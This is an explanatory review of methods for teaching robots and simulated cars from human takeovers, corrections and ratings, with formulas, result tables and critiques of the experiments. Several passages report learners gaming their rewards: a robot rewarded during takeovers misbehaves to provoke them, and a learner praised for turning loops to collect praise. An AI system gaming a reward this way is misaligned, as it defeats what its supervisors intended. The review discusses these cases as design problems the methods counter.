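With the fixed cost, the car learned to stay where it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to mistimed takeovers, which left the car unable to tell good driving from bad. Because human time was limited, each modified version had only one training run, while the full method had three. A fall from 83 per cent to zero is unlikely to be chance, but the 40 per cent result is less certain. If that result holds up, the car learns more from frequent short corrections than from a few long ones, which makes sense because the method applies its cost once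 per takeover.

### Fixed targets instead of an open-ended gap

HACO's difference keeps falling as the two values move apart, whether the gap is 2 or 200. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method Peng and colleagues developed, sets a target for each value instead. The corrective action should have the value +B and the overridden action −B:

loss = (Q of person's action − B)² + (Q of robot's action + B)².

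With B = 1, this multiplies out to

2 × (Q of robot's action − Q of person's action) + (Q of person's action)² + (Q of robot's action)² + 2.

The first part is twice HACO's difference. The squares stop the values from growing because the loss is zero at +1 and −1 and rises again beyond them. Where the person and the robot chose the same action, as at step 6 of the sidewalk drive, the two targets cancel and the value settles at 0.

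Peng and colleagues found that this limit mattered most when people gave extreme commands. On a gamepad, people tend to push the stick all the way, and without a limit on the values the policy quickly picks up these extremes. They compared the two methods in MetaDrive, the simulator Li and colleagues had used, which generates roads and traffic at random and keeps separate scenes for testing. Each car trained for 40,000 steps:

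| Person's controls | HACO: drives completed | HACO: steps under human control | PVP: drives completed | PVP: steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 36% | 53% | 81% | 26% |
| Gamepad | 0% | 71% | 92% | 19% |
| Keyboard | 14% | 48% | 86% | 37% |

The real gap between the methods is probably smaller than the gap in these figures. Li and colleagues had reached 83 per cent with HACO in only 30,000 steps, using a steering wheel. The two papers list different batch sizes and learning rates for HACO, so the later comparison may have used settings that suited it poorly. Peng and colleagues also ran competing methods fewer times than their own, and they report results for the best version of each policy saved during training.

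Peng and colleagues tried giving the robot a reward of +1 for every step under human control, but the policy learned nothing useful because the robot could collect the reward by misbehaving until the person took over. A reward of −1 for the overridden action would counter this, but the ordinary update can't use it because it needs the state that followed the action, and the robot never carried that action out. Setting a target directly on the Q-value avoids this problem because it doesn't require a next state.

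PVP repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. While the robot drives, the algorithm stores each state, action and next state in a robot buffer.
2. During a takeover, it stores the state, both actions and the next state in a human buffer.
3. For each update, it draws equally many steps from the two buffers.
4. It moves the Q-values of the human steps towards +B and −B, and applies the reward-free update to the steps from both buffers.
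5. It adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest Q-values.

### Three spots in a corridor

An invented example shows how the labels spread. A robot drives along a corridor through spots 1, 2 and 3, and a box stands just beyond spot 3. The robot drives straight at spots 1 and 2, and the person does not intervene. At spot 3 it proposes driving straight again, but the person takes over and steers left. B is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0.

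| Spot | Action | How the value arises | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | left (person) | label | +1 |
| 3 | straight on (robot, overridden) | label | −1 |
| 2 | straight on | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | straight on | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |

Nobody labelled anything at spots 1 and 2, but the first pass of the reward-free update gives spot 2 its value, and the next pass gives spot 1 its value. The robot now prefers to drive straight twice and then turn left.

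The table leaves out the effect of the reward-free update on the person's own step. If the drive ended right after the left turn, this update would pull the turn's value towards 0 while the label pulled it towards 1. With equal weights, the value would settle at 0.5, and the earlier values would be 0.45 and 0.405. The robot would still make the same choices.

In this example, only the positive label spreads back to earlier spots, because the update uses the best action available at spot 3. In the driving experiments, a policy network supplies that action, so the −1 can also spread while the network still proposes driving into the box. The penalties in IARL and RLIF teach the robot to avoid places where someone would step in, but not what to do there, whereas PVP teaches it what to do at spot 3 but gives it no reason to avoid that spot. If spot 2 had a side door to a room where nobody had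 ever intervened, driving through it would be worth 0, and the robot would still head towards the box.

The spreading of values turned out to be essential. Without the reward-free update, PVP completed 22 per cent of its test drives in MetaDrive instead of 86 per cent. Peng and colleagues tested the other parts in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the policy saw the road from above:

| Version of PVP | Drives completed in CARLA |
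|---|---|
| Full method | 73% |
| With the simulator's reward added | 47% |
| Steps not drawn equally from the two buffers | 33% |
| Robot's own steps discarded | 33% |
| HACO's difference instead of fixed targets | 27% |
| Random variation in the robot's actions | 20% |

The equal draw matters more as the robot improves. If the person drives only 5 per cent of the steps, a random draw from a single store contains 5 per cent human steps, whereas PVP's draw always contains 50 per cent. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive. This takes only a moment, so few of the recorded steps show it, and with a single store the car sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations.

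Random variation in the car's actions was harmful partly because it made the car harder to supervise. Supervisors reported that they struggled to respond when the jittery car suddenly veered towards a side road, and they had to control it for nearly twice as many steps as without the variation. PVP's policy therefore always takes its highest-rated action, and variety comes only from the traffic, the person and the changing policy. In a user study with five students, PVP scored 4.7 out of 5 for lack of stress and HACO scored 2.3.

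### Fifteen minutes with a real robot

In all these experiments the vehicles were simulated. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took PVP to two real machines: a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the fixed targets, with B = 1, and the two buffers. It adds behaviour cloning to the policy's objective, so the policy minimises

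−Q(state, policy's action) + cloning loss on the person's corrective actions.

In PVP, a correction changes the policy only through the Q-values. With the added loss, it also changes the policy directly, which keeps the robot's actions close to those in the data. IARL's drone needed a similar addition to stop crashing.

The navigation task took place in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with obstacles and people walking about. Five times a second, the robot received a colour image and a depth image, each reduced to 84 by 84 points, together with those of the four previous steps. It output a forward speed and a turning speed. It had no map, no reward and no prior training. The person supervised it with a joystick for 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes, within a session that lasted up to 15 minutes because the computer also needed time for training. (Peng and colleagues' project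 page gives 20 minutes for this task.)

The researchers then tested the robot alone, with 20 trials for each of four subtasks. For comparison, they trained a policy by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving:

| Subtask | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight along an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Passing static obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Passing a moving person | 90% | 45% |
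| Emergency stop when someone steps in front, then moving on | 100% | 60% |

The cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, and sometimes made emergency stops for no reason. This is another example of distribution shift. During PVP4Real's training, by contrast, the robot got into such positions and the person showed it how to leave them.

The same effect is clearer in a second task. The robot had to follow a walking person at about 4 metres, and failed if the distance fell below 1 metre or rose above 5, or if it lost sight of the person. Its only input was the position and size of a box drawn around the person in the camera image. On the Go2, PVP4Real succeeded in every trial, including 20 in which the person walked off sideways at the start, which nobody had done during training. The cloned policy failed all 20 of those. On the delivery robot, PVP4Real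 succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on how the person walked, and cloning in 45 to 100 per cent.

These trials show that a real robot can learn a simple navigation skill from camera images in minutes, guided only by a person's corrections. They don't show which part of the method made this possible. The two policies differed both in where their data came from and in whether they used proxy values, and the team didn't test plain PVP or a method that only copies corrections on the real robots. Peng and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary between training sessions. In their simulated comparison, where a trained policy stood in for the person, PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP. The project page says the robots also worked in places where they had not trained, but gives no success rates for those places.

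In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University applied the same idea to an unmanned ground vehicle, which learned on real campus roads among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. They kept PVP's labels but had the network estimate a distribution of possible values, described by a mean and a spread. The vehicle received distances to obstacles, its position in the lane and the next 30 points of its route. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten per second, or 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two.

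At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over often. The takeover rate fell until about 50,000 steps, jumped when the team introduced more traffic, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route without help. It also drove a second route it had not trained on. The paper describes these drives but gives no success rates and compares no other method on the vehicle, so the result is best read as showing that such training is feasible.

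HACO, PVP and PVP4Real all come from one circle of researchers, so the Tianjin group's simulations are a useful check. When the group ran PVP in MetaDrive, PVP completed 80 per cent of the test drives after 50,000 steps, close to the results of Peng and colleagues. The distributional version completed 83 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### One correction, several predicted states

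All these methods attach a correction to the state where the person gave it. A careful supervisor steps in early, so that state is often still safe. The robot gets no instruction for the more dangerous states it would have reached a moment later, and the person may have to correct the same mistake again there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this problem with PPL, a method that uses a forecast both to help the person decide when to take over and to create extra training data.

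Every ten steps, or once a second, the software predicts where the car would go if it repeated its current action for the next ten steps. It draws this path on the screen as a row of dots, green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a crash. The person then decides whether to take over for the next ten steps.

Suppose the car proposes driving straight towards a parked van, and the person steers left. PPL records that left is better than straight in the current state. It then predicts the next L states the car would have reached by driving straight, and records the same preference for each. With L = 4, every step under human control gives five preference pairs.

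PPL has no proxy value. It changes the policy directly, by minimising

−log σ(β × [log P(person's action) − log P(robot's action)]) + cloning loss,

where P is the probability the policy gives to an action in the recorded or predicted state, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the team set to 0.1. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.1 and the robot's 0.4, the first term is 0.76. If training reverses the two probabilities, it falls to 0.63. The cloning loss covers only the states in which the person really drove.

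If L is small, the pairs don't reach the dangerous states, but if L is large, the person's action may no longer suit the predicted state. For example, a gentle left turn works when the van is ten metres away, but at one metre the person would brake or turn much harder.

Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a theorem. The gap between the person's return and the robot's is at most of the order of

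√(ε + label error) + state mismatch.

ε measures how much worse the policy fits the preference pairs than the person's own policy does. The label error measures how much the recorded pairs differ from those one would get by asking the person in each predicted state. The state mismatch measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the robot visits by itself. A larger L reduces the state mismatch but increases the label error. The result assumes a small β and limits on how much action values and log-probabilities can vary.

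The theorem explains why a middle value of L should work best, but the bound is too loose to identify that value. In the full version, the square root limits how much the two policies can differ, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never choose the same action. With β = 0.1, a perfect fit to the pairs, and log-probabilities that vary by at most 1, the limit is 0.41 for a label error of 0.01 and still 0.11 for perfect labels.

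The team chose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps (0.4 seconds of driving), levelled off and then fell. For a robot arm that had to fit a metal ring over a peg, the team used L = 6, so the best value depends on the task. L does not need to be very precise in MetaDrive, where any value from 3 to 5 gave better results after 10,000 steps than PVP had after 15,000.

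### What the forecast adds

Cai and colleagues compared PPL with earlier methods in MetaDrive, with real people supervising. Every method that used interventions had 10,000 steps:

| Method | Test drives completed | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 2,900 |
| PVP | 46% | 4,900 |
| HACO | 11% | 6,300 |

PPL's training took 12 minutes. The person completed 95 per cent of the drives, and a policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of that person's driving completed none. The comparison measures how well each method does with little practice, not how good it can become. PVP reached over 80 per cent after 40,000 steps in its own tests, and HACO reached 83 per cent after 30,000.

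To find out which parts of PPL matter, the team used a simulated expert that took over whenever the forecast showed a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving:

| Version of PPL | Drives completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Forecast that treats all other traffic as stationary | 78% |
| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Random action in place of the robot's | 38% |
| Person's action copied in the predicted states, without comparison | 36% |
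| Preference pairs only | 4% |

Adding the preference pairs to cloning nearly doubles its success rate, but the pairs fail on their own. Training the robot to copy the expert's action in the predicted states works slightly worse than ignoring those states, while training it to prefer that action to its own helps a great deal. This fits the van example, where the gentle turn may be wrong at one metre but is still better than driving straight on.

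The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. The version that treated all other traffic as stationary used a simple formula for the car's motion and ran about 3,000 steps a second on an ordinary processor. When Cai and colleagues added random errors of up to 25 per cent to the predicted states, PPL still did better than the other methods in MetaDrive. But all of these tests used the simulated expert, so they don't measure how much the dots on the screen help a person. They also tested PPL only in simulation, where the simulator itself can supply the forecast. It is much harder to predict how a pedestrian on a real sidewalk will move in the next second.

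### Right, or just better

All four methods assume that the person's corrections are good. HACO always treats the corrective action as better than the agent's, and PVP assumes that people always demonstrate the behaviour they want. PVP4Real makes the stronger assumption that the person's actions are optimal, while PPL assumes that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor corrections damage PVP's learning.

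Even a competent correction can teach the wrong habit. Li and colleagues noticed that cars trained with HACO drove slowly and often gave way at junctions when they didn't need to. The supervisors usually braked to get the car out of trouble, which was sensible each time, but the car learned to be just as cautious in normal driving. If every corrective action is labelled +1, the label doesn't show whether the action is good in general or only in an emergency.

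A weaker assumption is that the correction is better than what it replaced, but not necessarily the best action. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) builds a value function on this basis, using 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm while it picked up and placed objects. One set of preference pairs compares the corrected movement with the movement the robot had planned, at 30 matching points along the two paths. A second set ranks each moment before the takeover above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse. This assumption is close to Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding about stalled progress.

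Values learned from the corrections were better at identifying where the person wanted the object to go. Values learned from the time before the takeover were better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these values to train a policy, so they don't know whether a robot that assumes less about its supervisor also learns to move better.

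## How are corrections and demonstrations combined with a reward?

A robot that learns only from corrections also picks up its supervisor's habits, such as the needless braking seen in cars trained with HACO. If it also has a reward, it can check whether the person's action led to a better result than its own. The reward defines the task, and the human data shorten the search because the robot does not have to discover by chance that steering around a parked van increases its reward. Most of these systems date from 2019 to 2023.

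### The standard recipe

Most of them use *actor-critic* learning, which trains two networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values, and the *actor* is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot drives, with some random variation in its commands, and the person takes over when necessary.
2. Every step goes into the replay buffer, with the state, the executed action, the reward, the next state and the takeover signal I.
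3. The critic moves its estimate for the executed action towards the usual target, whoever chose the action.
4. The actor changes so as to reduce

loss = −Q(state, actor's action) + w × I × (actor's action − person's action)².

The first term pushes the actor towards actions with high Q-values. The second is an imitation term like IARL's, and w is the imitation weight.

In principle, the actor could learn what the person knows through the critic alone, without the imitation term. But the actor improves in small steps, each in the direction that raises the Q-value. Suppose a robot at some spot steers 5 degrees right, and steering further right has a slightly higher Q-value. The critic may have learned from the person that steering 12 degrees left has an even higher Q-value, but the actor keeps moving right because the values dip in between. The imitation term moves the actor left toward the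 person's action, even where the Q-value falls.

### Demonstrations, then interventions, then a reward

The order in which a person gives guidance also matters. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated complete landings, and the drone learned to copy them. It then flew by itself while the person watched and took over when necessary. The software added each correction to the data and retrained the policy during the session.

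Four people each trained drones in three ways: with demonstrations only, with interventions only, and with half the episodes using demonstrations and half using interventions. A landing counted as successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the platform's centre. After 8 episodes, drones with the mixed training landed successfully 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for demonstrations alone. After 20 episodes, the rates were 90 and 76 per cent. Interventions alone did worst, because a drone that starts with random behaviour needs many corrections before it does anything useful.

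The mixed training also used 38 per cent less human data in the 20-episode condition, about 1,570 recorded steps, or two and a half minutes at the controls. Only four people took part, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The team did not compare skilled with unskilled pilots or count crashes during training.

For comparison, a standard on-policy algorithm practised without human help, receiving a reward only for successful landings, and failed to learn the task in 1,000 episodes. The team then fixed the throttle and heading, so that the drone descended by itself and the algorithm controlled only two tilts. With this change, the algorithm landed the drone every time after about 500 episodes. Much of the benefit of the human data therefore came from showing the algorithm how to descend steadily, which a learner rarely discovers by chance.

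None of the human-trained drones learned from a reward. Goecks added one in the 2020 dissertation. The method pre-trains the policy on human data, then combines behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning in one loss and keeps replaying the human steps. The dissertation reports that this method learned faster than the leading algorithms of the time and needed less practice.

### Forty people in a driving simulator

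The largest of these early studies tested how much the imitation weight matters. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) recruited 40 people to supervise a simulated car that had to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road. The car controlled only its steering. Its reward penalised closeness to the roadside and to the vehicle in front, jerky steering, and collisions, which ended the drive. The reward also included a penalty at the first step of each human takeover.

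Their method, Hug-DRL, recalculates the imitation weight for every human step:

w = λᵏ × (e^(Q of person's action − Q of actor's action) − 1), or zero if that comes out negative,

where k is the number of the episode and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the person's action 1 point higher than the actor's, the bracket is 1.72. With a λ of 0.99 (an invented value), the weight falls to 0.63 after 100 episodes and 0.08 after 300. If the critic rates the person's action lower, the car doesn't copy it at all.

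In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers each guided three methods without knowing which was which. They could take over in 30 of every 100 episodes, and training lasted 500 episodes. Wu and colleagues then tested the cars in five traffic scenes that were not part of the training, together with two that had learned by imitation alone:

| Method | How the policy uses corrections | Average training episode | Test drives completed |
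|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | copies them with a changing weight | 93 steps | 100% |
| IA-RL, adapted from IARL | copies them with a fixed weight | 83 steps | 65% |
| HI-RL | through the critic only | 76 steps | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning without a person | – | 44 steps | 85% |
| DAgger | imitation only | – | 85% |
| Behaviour cloning | imitation only | – | 73% |

Guidance clearly sped up learning. Hug-DRL needed 171 episodes to reach the average reward that IA-RL had at the end of training. By the same calculation, it passed the unguided car's final reward after about 133 episodes. The longer episodes suggest that collisions came later, but they partly reflect the person's rescues, and the study doesn't report how many collisions happened during training.

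In the tests, however, two of the three guided methods completed fewer drives than the car trained without human guidance. The percentages appear to come from only 26 drives per method, so each drive counts for about four percentage points, but IA-RL still completed five fewer drives than the unguided car. Wu and colleagues suspect that poor human actions disturbed IA-RL's training.

Another 15 people helped improve cars that could already drive. They could take over during ten episodes, and each car then drove 20 more alone. While the person was there, all three guided methods earned about the same reward (1.02 to 1.06). When the cars drove alone, the reward was 0.92 for Hug-DRL, 0.76 for IA-RL and only 0.19 for HI-RL. HI-RL's drop fits the problem of the actor stuck on the wrong side of a dip, because its critic learns from the corrections but its actor never copies them.

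Wu and colleagues conclude that the supervisor needs no particular skill. They compared ten people who had practised on the simulator with ten who had not, and the difference in training reward (−0.21 against −0.48, p = 0.11) was not statistically significant. A driving licence made no significant difference either, with five people in each group. These groups are too small to show that skill is irrelevant, and the gap between practised and unpractised supervisors was larger than the reported spread within either group. The results do show that novices can provide useful guidance.

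### Replaying the useful steps more often

PVP draws equally from two buffers so that the few human steps don't get lost among the robot's. *Prioritised replay* can serve the same purpose with a single buffer. It draws some steps more often than others, usually those where the critic's estimate was furthest from its target. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, added a bonus for good human steps:

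priority = size of the critic's error + e^(Q of person's action − Q of actor's action).

The second term applies only to steps under human control, and it favours good guidance but never completely filters out bad guidance. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6. If the critic's error is 0.5 and the person's action has a Q-value 1 point higher than the actor's, the priority is 3.2, and the algorithm draws the step about three times as often as a robot step with the same error. If the person's Q-value is 2 points lower than the actor's, the algorithm still draws the step about 15 per cent more often.

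The team tested this method, PHIL, in simulation on an unprotected left turn and on steering through congested traffic. For these comparisons, the team recorded people on a driving simulator, trained a model to imitate them, and used the model instead of live participants to guide every method under the same conditions. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out a real supervisor's fatigue and changes of mind.

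In the left-turn task, where training ran for up to 400 episodes, PHIL needed fewer than 50 to match the best final reward of any other method. In the traffic jam, it needed about 220 episodes to match the other methods' best distance before a collision. It had the highest success rate in all six test conditions, with 50 drives in each. When the team replaced a third of the expert's actions with random ones, PHIL's test results hardly changed. This suggests that the expert can make many mistakes without doing PHIL much harm, although random errors may do less harm than a consistent bad habit.

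PHIL keeps human and robot steps in one buffer, and it learned faster than a version with two. This may not contradict the experience with PVP, because the two-buffer version drew human steps only in proportion to their number and so lost the main advantage of keeping them separate.

Like Hug-DRL, PHIL shapes the reward at interventions. It subtracts 10 points at the first step of a takeover, the same penalty as for a crash. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the person always steps in when the next state would be unacceptable. The proof relies on a known theorem about reward changes in which points deducted when the car enters a bad state are returned when it leaves. PHIL never returns the points, and the proof omits the step at which the car leaves. The conclusion still holds if the best policy never provokes a takeover, because the penalty then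 only lowers the scores of other policies. A nervous supervisor who also interrupts good driving would break that condition, and Wu and colleagues accept that people's judgement is unlikely to stay constant.

### From the simulator to a ground vehicle

Human data can also shorten training done entirely in simulation. In *Accelerated Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a mobile robot learned to avoid collisions using prioritised replay of its own experience and recordings of a human player. It needed 16 per cent as many training steps as a standard actor-critic algorithm in one simulated environment and 20 per cent as many in another. The policy then ran on a real robot without further training.

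Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning With Sim-to-Real Transfer for Autonomous Navigation*, combined the imitation term, prioritised human replay and the penalty at takeovers to train a small network for unmanned ground vehicles. The training took place in simulation, with a person intervening. To narrow the gap between simulated and real images, they gave the network a cleaned-up version of the robot's camera input. The vehicles then drove to randomly chosen goals indoors and outdoors, among fixed and moving obstacles.

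The team also put a trained vehicle in an unfamiliar situation where its policy would have caused collisions. A person took over remotely, and the algorithm adjusted the policy during the session until the vehicle could handle the situation alone. This is probably the most practical use of the method, because most of the training happens in simulation and a person is needed only for situations the simulation didn't cover.

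Wu and colleagues report that their vehicles reached goals more reliably and safely than those using earlier learning-based and conventional planning methods. The project page by Wu, Zhou and colleagues illustrates this with recordings of individual drives, but it doesn't give the number of participants or collision rates, or compare the supervisors' skill. The recordings show that transfer to a real vehicle is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

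### Ending the sum at the takeover

A robot that gets credit for the person's good driving may learn to provoke takeovers, as with HACO. IARL counters this with a fixed penalty, but a penalty of 5, which suits a reward of 7, would have little effect if the reward were 700.

Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, solve this by ending the sum of future rewards at the takeover, as Kendall and colleagues had done with their car. Whatever the person earns afterwards can't make the robot's mistake look good. The step before the takeover receives a constant instead of the task reward, and this constant must satisfy

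takeover constant < smallest possible task reward ÷ (1 − discount factor).

The right-hand side is the value of earning the smallest reward forever. Even the worst drive without a takeover is then worth more than an immediate takeover. Designers can use any reward whose minimum they know, and use the rule to calculate how low to set the constant.

For their real robot, Parnichkun and colleagues used a reward of 1 per step and 40 for finishing, a takeover constant of 0 and a discount factor of 0.95. Driving forever without finishing gives a discounted return of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Driving for ten steps and then finishing gives 32, while ten steps followed by a takeover give 8. The reward therefore favors avoiding takeovers and finishing quickly.

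ReIL adds behaviour cloning to the actor's objective, with full weight on the person's actions and a tenth of that weight on the robot's own. The cloning discourages untried actions whose Q-values may be far too high.

The robot had one camera, chose a speed and a turning rate twice a second, and moved at no more than 10 centimetres a second. Training lasted 100 or 200 episodes, each with a new arrangement of obstacles. A typical episode lasted 40 steps, so the robot covered two metres at most. The person controlled an average of 3.7 steps per episode with ReIL and 4.6 with HG-DAgger, which copies only the corrections and had a head start from demonstrations.

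The difference was clearer when both methods trained afterwards on all the recorded data. ReIL's robot needed 0.27 supervised steps per episode, compared with 1.0 for HG-DAgger, and its turning rate changed about a third as much from step to step. HG-DAgger's robot had swerved more and more as corrections accumulated, because it had learned to recover from bad positions but not to avoid them. A version of ReIL without the reward took longer and longer to finish its episodes, because it copied its own poor driving and had no way to distinguish worse actions from better ones.

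On a second task, driving up to a target, neither method needed help after training on the recorded data, so the reward made little difference there. Parnichkun and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred or how many people supervised, and they did not compare people of different skill. Their only direct comparison with IARL used a simulated pole on a cart, where ReIL succeeded in all 20 runs and their own version of IARL succeeded in 16.

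### Doing better than the teacher

Behaviour cloning can at best reproduce the person's behaviour. A robot that also learns from a reward can do better than the person if the reward measures what matters, the robot tries actions the person didn't demonstrate, and the imitation term lets it keep the actions that work better.

An invented example shows how the weight decides this. To pass an obstacle, the best steering angle is 4 degrees, but the cautious person always steers 12. Suppose the critic has learned that value falls with the square of the distance from 4 degrees. The actor then settles at

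angle = (4 + w × 12) ÷ (1 + w).

With an imitation weight of w = 3, the robot steers 10 degrees, and more practice doesn't help because the imitation term pulls it back each time. With w = 0.1, it steers 4.7 degrees. Early in training, however, the critic may wrongly rate −20 degrees, towards the obstacle, as the best angle. The robot would then steer −17 degrees with w = 0.1, but a safe +4 with w = 3. Hug-DRL therefore starts with a high weight to protect the robot from a bad critic, then lowers it over time so that the robot can benefit from a good one.

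PHIL is the clearest case of a robot outperforming its teacher, in this case a simulated expert. In the left turn, which takes about 21 metres to complete, PHIL travelled 21.28 metres on average, with almost no variation. The expert averaged 20.70 metres and sometimes fell well short. In ordinary congestion, the two were practically equal. The expert was a deliberately imperfect copy of a person, so Wu and colleagues showed that a learner can beat a mediocre teacher but did not establish that it can beat a good driver.

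A reward can also worsen performance, as it did when Peng and colleagues added one to PVP. If the reward describes good driving poorly, a robot that is free to maximise it will drive differently from the person, and worse.

Recent systems still weight human actions in proportion to their Q-value advantage. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 167 per cent better sample efficiency than standard reinforcement learning on three driving tasks. Counted the way the earlier papers count it, that means the method needed a little over a third as much training experience. It performed 14 per cent better than a leading human-guided method, and its policy ran on a real vehicle using cleaned-up images. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multi-Task Generalization in Autonomous Navigation*, kept the person in the loop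 but replaced the simple actor with a diffusion policy, which produces a command by gradually removing noise from a random one. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, kept the imitation term for their delivery robot and dropped the reward.

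## How can a person teach by rating or comparing what the robot does?

Unlike takeovers and demonstrations, rating and comparing require no driving skill. But a judgement doesn't give the robot a command to copy, so the learning algorithm has to rely on an assumption about what the judgement means.

The simplest way to use praise is to treat it as a reward that the robot should maximize, but this can trap the robot in a loop. If a person praises the robot every time it turns towards its goal, it can earn praise forever by turning away and back again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which learners fell into such loops.

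### Praise for doing better than usual

They also ran an online experiment to test whether people always rate the same action the same way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step they moved a slider between punishment and praise, which the researchers scored from −50 to +50. The dog made three walks, all programmed in advance. On the third, every participant saw the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but took too long. On the first two, the dog had either cut through the green squares, taken the mediocre route or taken the best one.

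People whose dog had been bad before gave the first step of the third walk an average rating of +9.8. Those whose dog had been mediocre all along gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The step was identical for all three groups, so the participants were comparing it with what the dog usually did.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in a similar way, called the *advantage*:

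advantage = Q-value of the action − average Q-value under the robot's current policy.

Suppose that in front of an obstacle, driving on has a Q-value of 2, braking 5 and steering around it 10. For a robot that nearly always drives on, braking has an advantage of about +3. Once the robot has learned to steer around obstacles, braking has an advantage of −5, and steering has an advantage of 0 because it is now what the robot normally does. A trainer whose ratings follow the advantage will praise braking at first, criticise it later, and gradually stop commenting on good habits.

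The dog ratings match this only roughly. A dog that repeats its mediocre route is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is zero, yet people punished it more than the dog that had got worse, perhaps because the lack of progress annoyed them. The only reliable difference in the ratings was between the formerly bad dog and the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In ordinary actor-critic learning, the critic calculates after each step how much better or worse things went than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage. COACH removes the critic and uses the person's rating instead:

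change in policy = learning rate × rating × (direction that makes the action more likely).

A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage on average, the policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it. The trainer can't see the policy, though, and has to infer it by watching the robot.

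People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The team's robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so up to 24 actions could pass before a rating arrived. COACH therefore applies each rating to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the ones before it. For ratings of +1 and −1, the weight halves about every half second. To reinforce a whole sequence of actions, the trainer could also give a +4, whose weight takes nearly four minutes to halve.

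One of the researchers used a game controller to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing off when the ball was near and turning away when it was far
- driving to a cylinder with an orange top
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. For the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a +4 to reinforce the whole trip. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

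An earlier method, TAMER, learns to predict the rating for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that involved the cylinder, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned. After a burst of praise for standing still, a single further reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for standing still fell and the robot drove off, whereas with COACH any praise strengthens the behaviour.

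The TurtleBot experiment had one expert trainer, and hand-built image features already picked out the colours of the ball and cylinder. It shows how quickly ratings can teach a simple response to a visible object, but not whether a novice could use them to teach a robot the much harder task of crossing a busy room.

### Tuning a planner instead of replacing it

Ratings can achieve more if the robot can already drive. Many robots use a conventional planner that predicts where various combinations of speed and turning rate would lead, then scores them by progress and distance from obstacles. The planner has settings, such as the top speed and how much space to leave around obstacles, and one group of settings rarely suits every place. With the same settings, a robot may crawl through an open hall and then get stuck in a narrow passage.

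Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, used takeovers to find better settings for a robot's planner. One of them followed a wheeled Jackal robot through an obstacle course and intervened four times, twice where the planner got stuck and twice where it drove slowly or jerkily. Each time, they drove the robot back to where the trouble had started and recorded a short stretch of good driving. A search program then looked for the eight settings that would bring the planner's commands closest to the person's. For one tight spot, it cut the padding from 30 to 2 centimetres and the top speed from 0.5 to 0.26 metres a second. For an open area, it raised the top speed to 1.91 metres a second.

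On later drives, a network compares the laser scan with the four recorded situations and chooses the matching settings. If the network's confidence is below 80 per cent, the planner goes back to its default settings.

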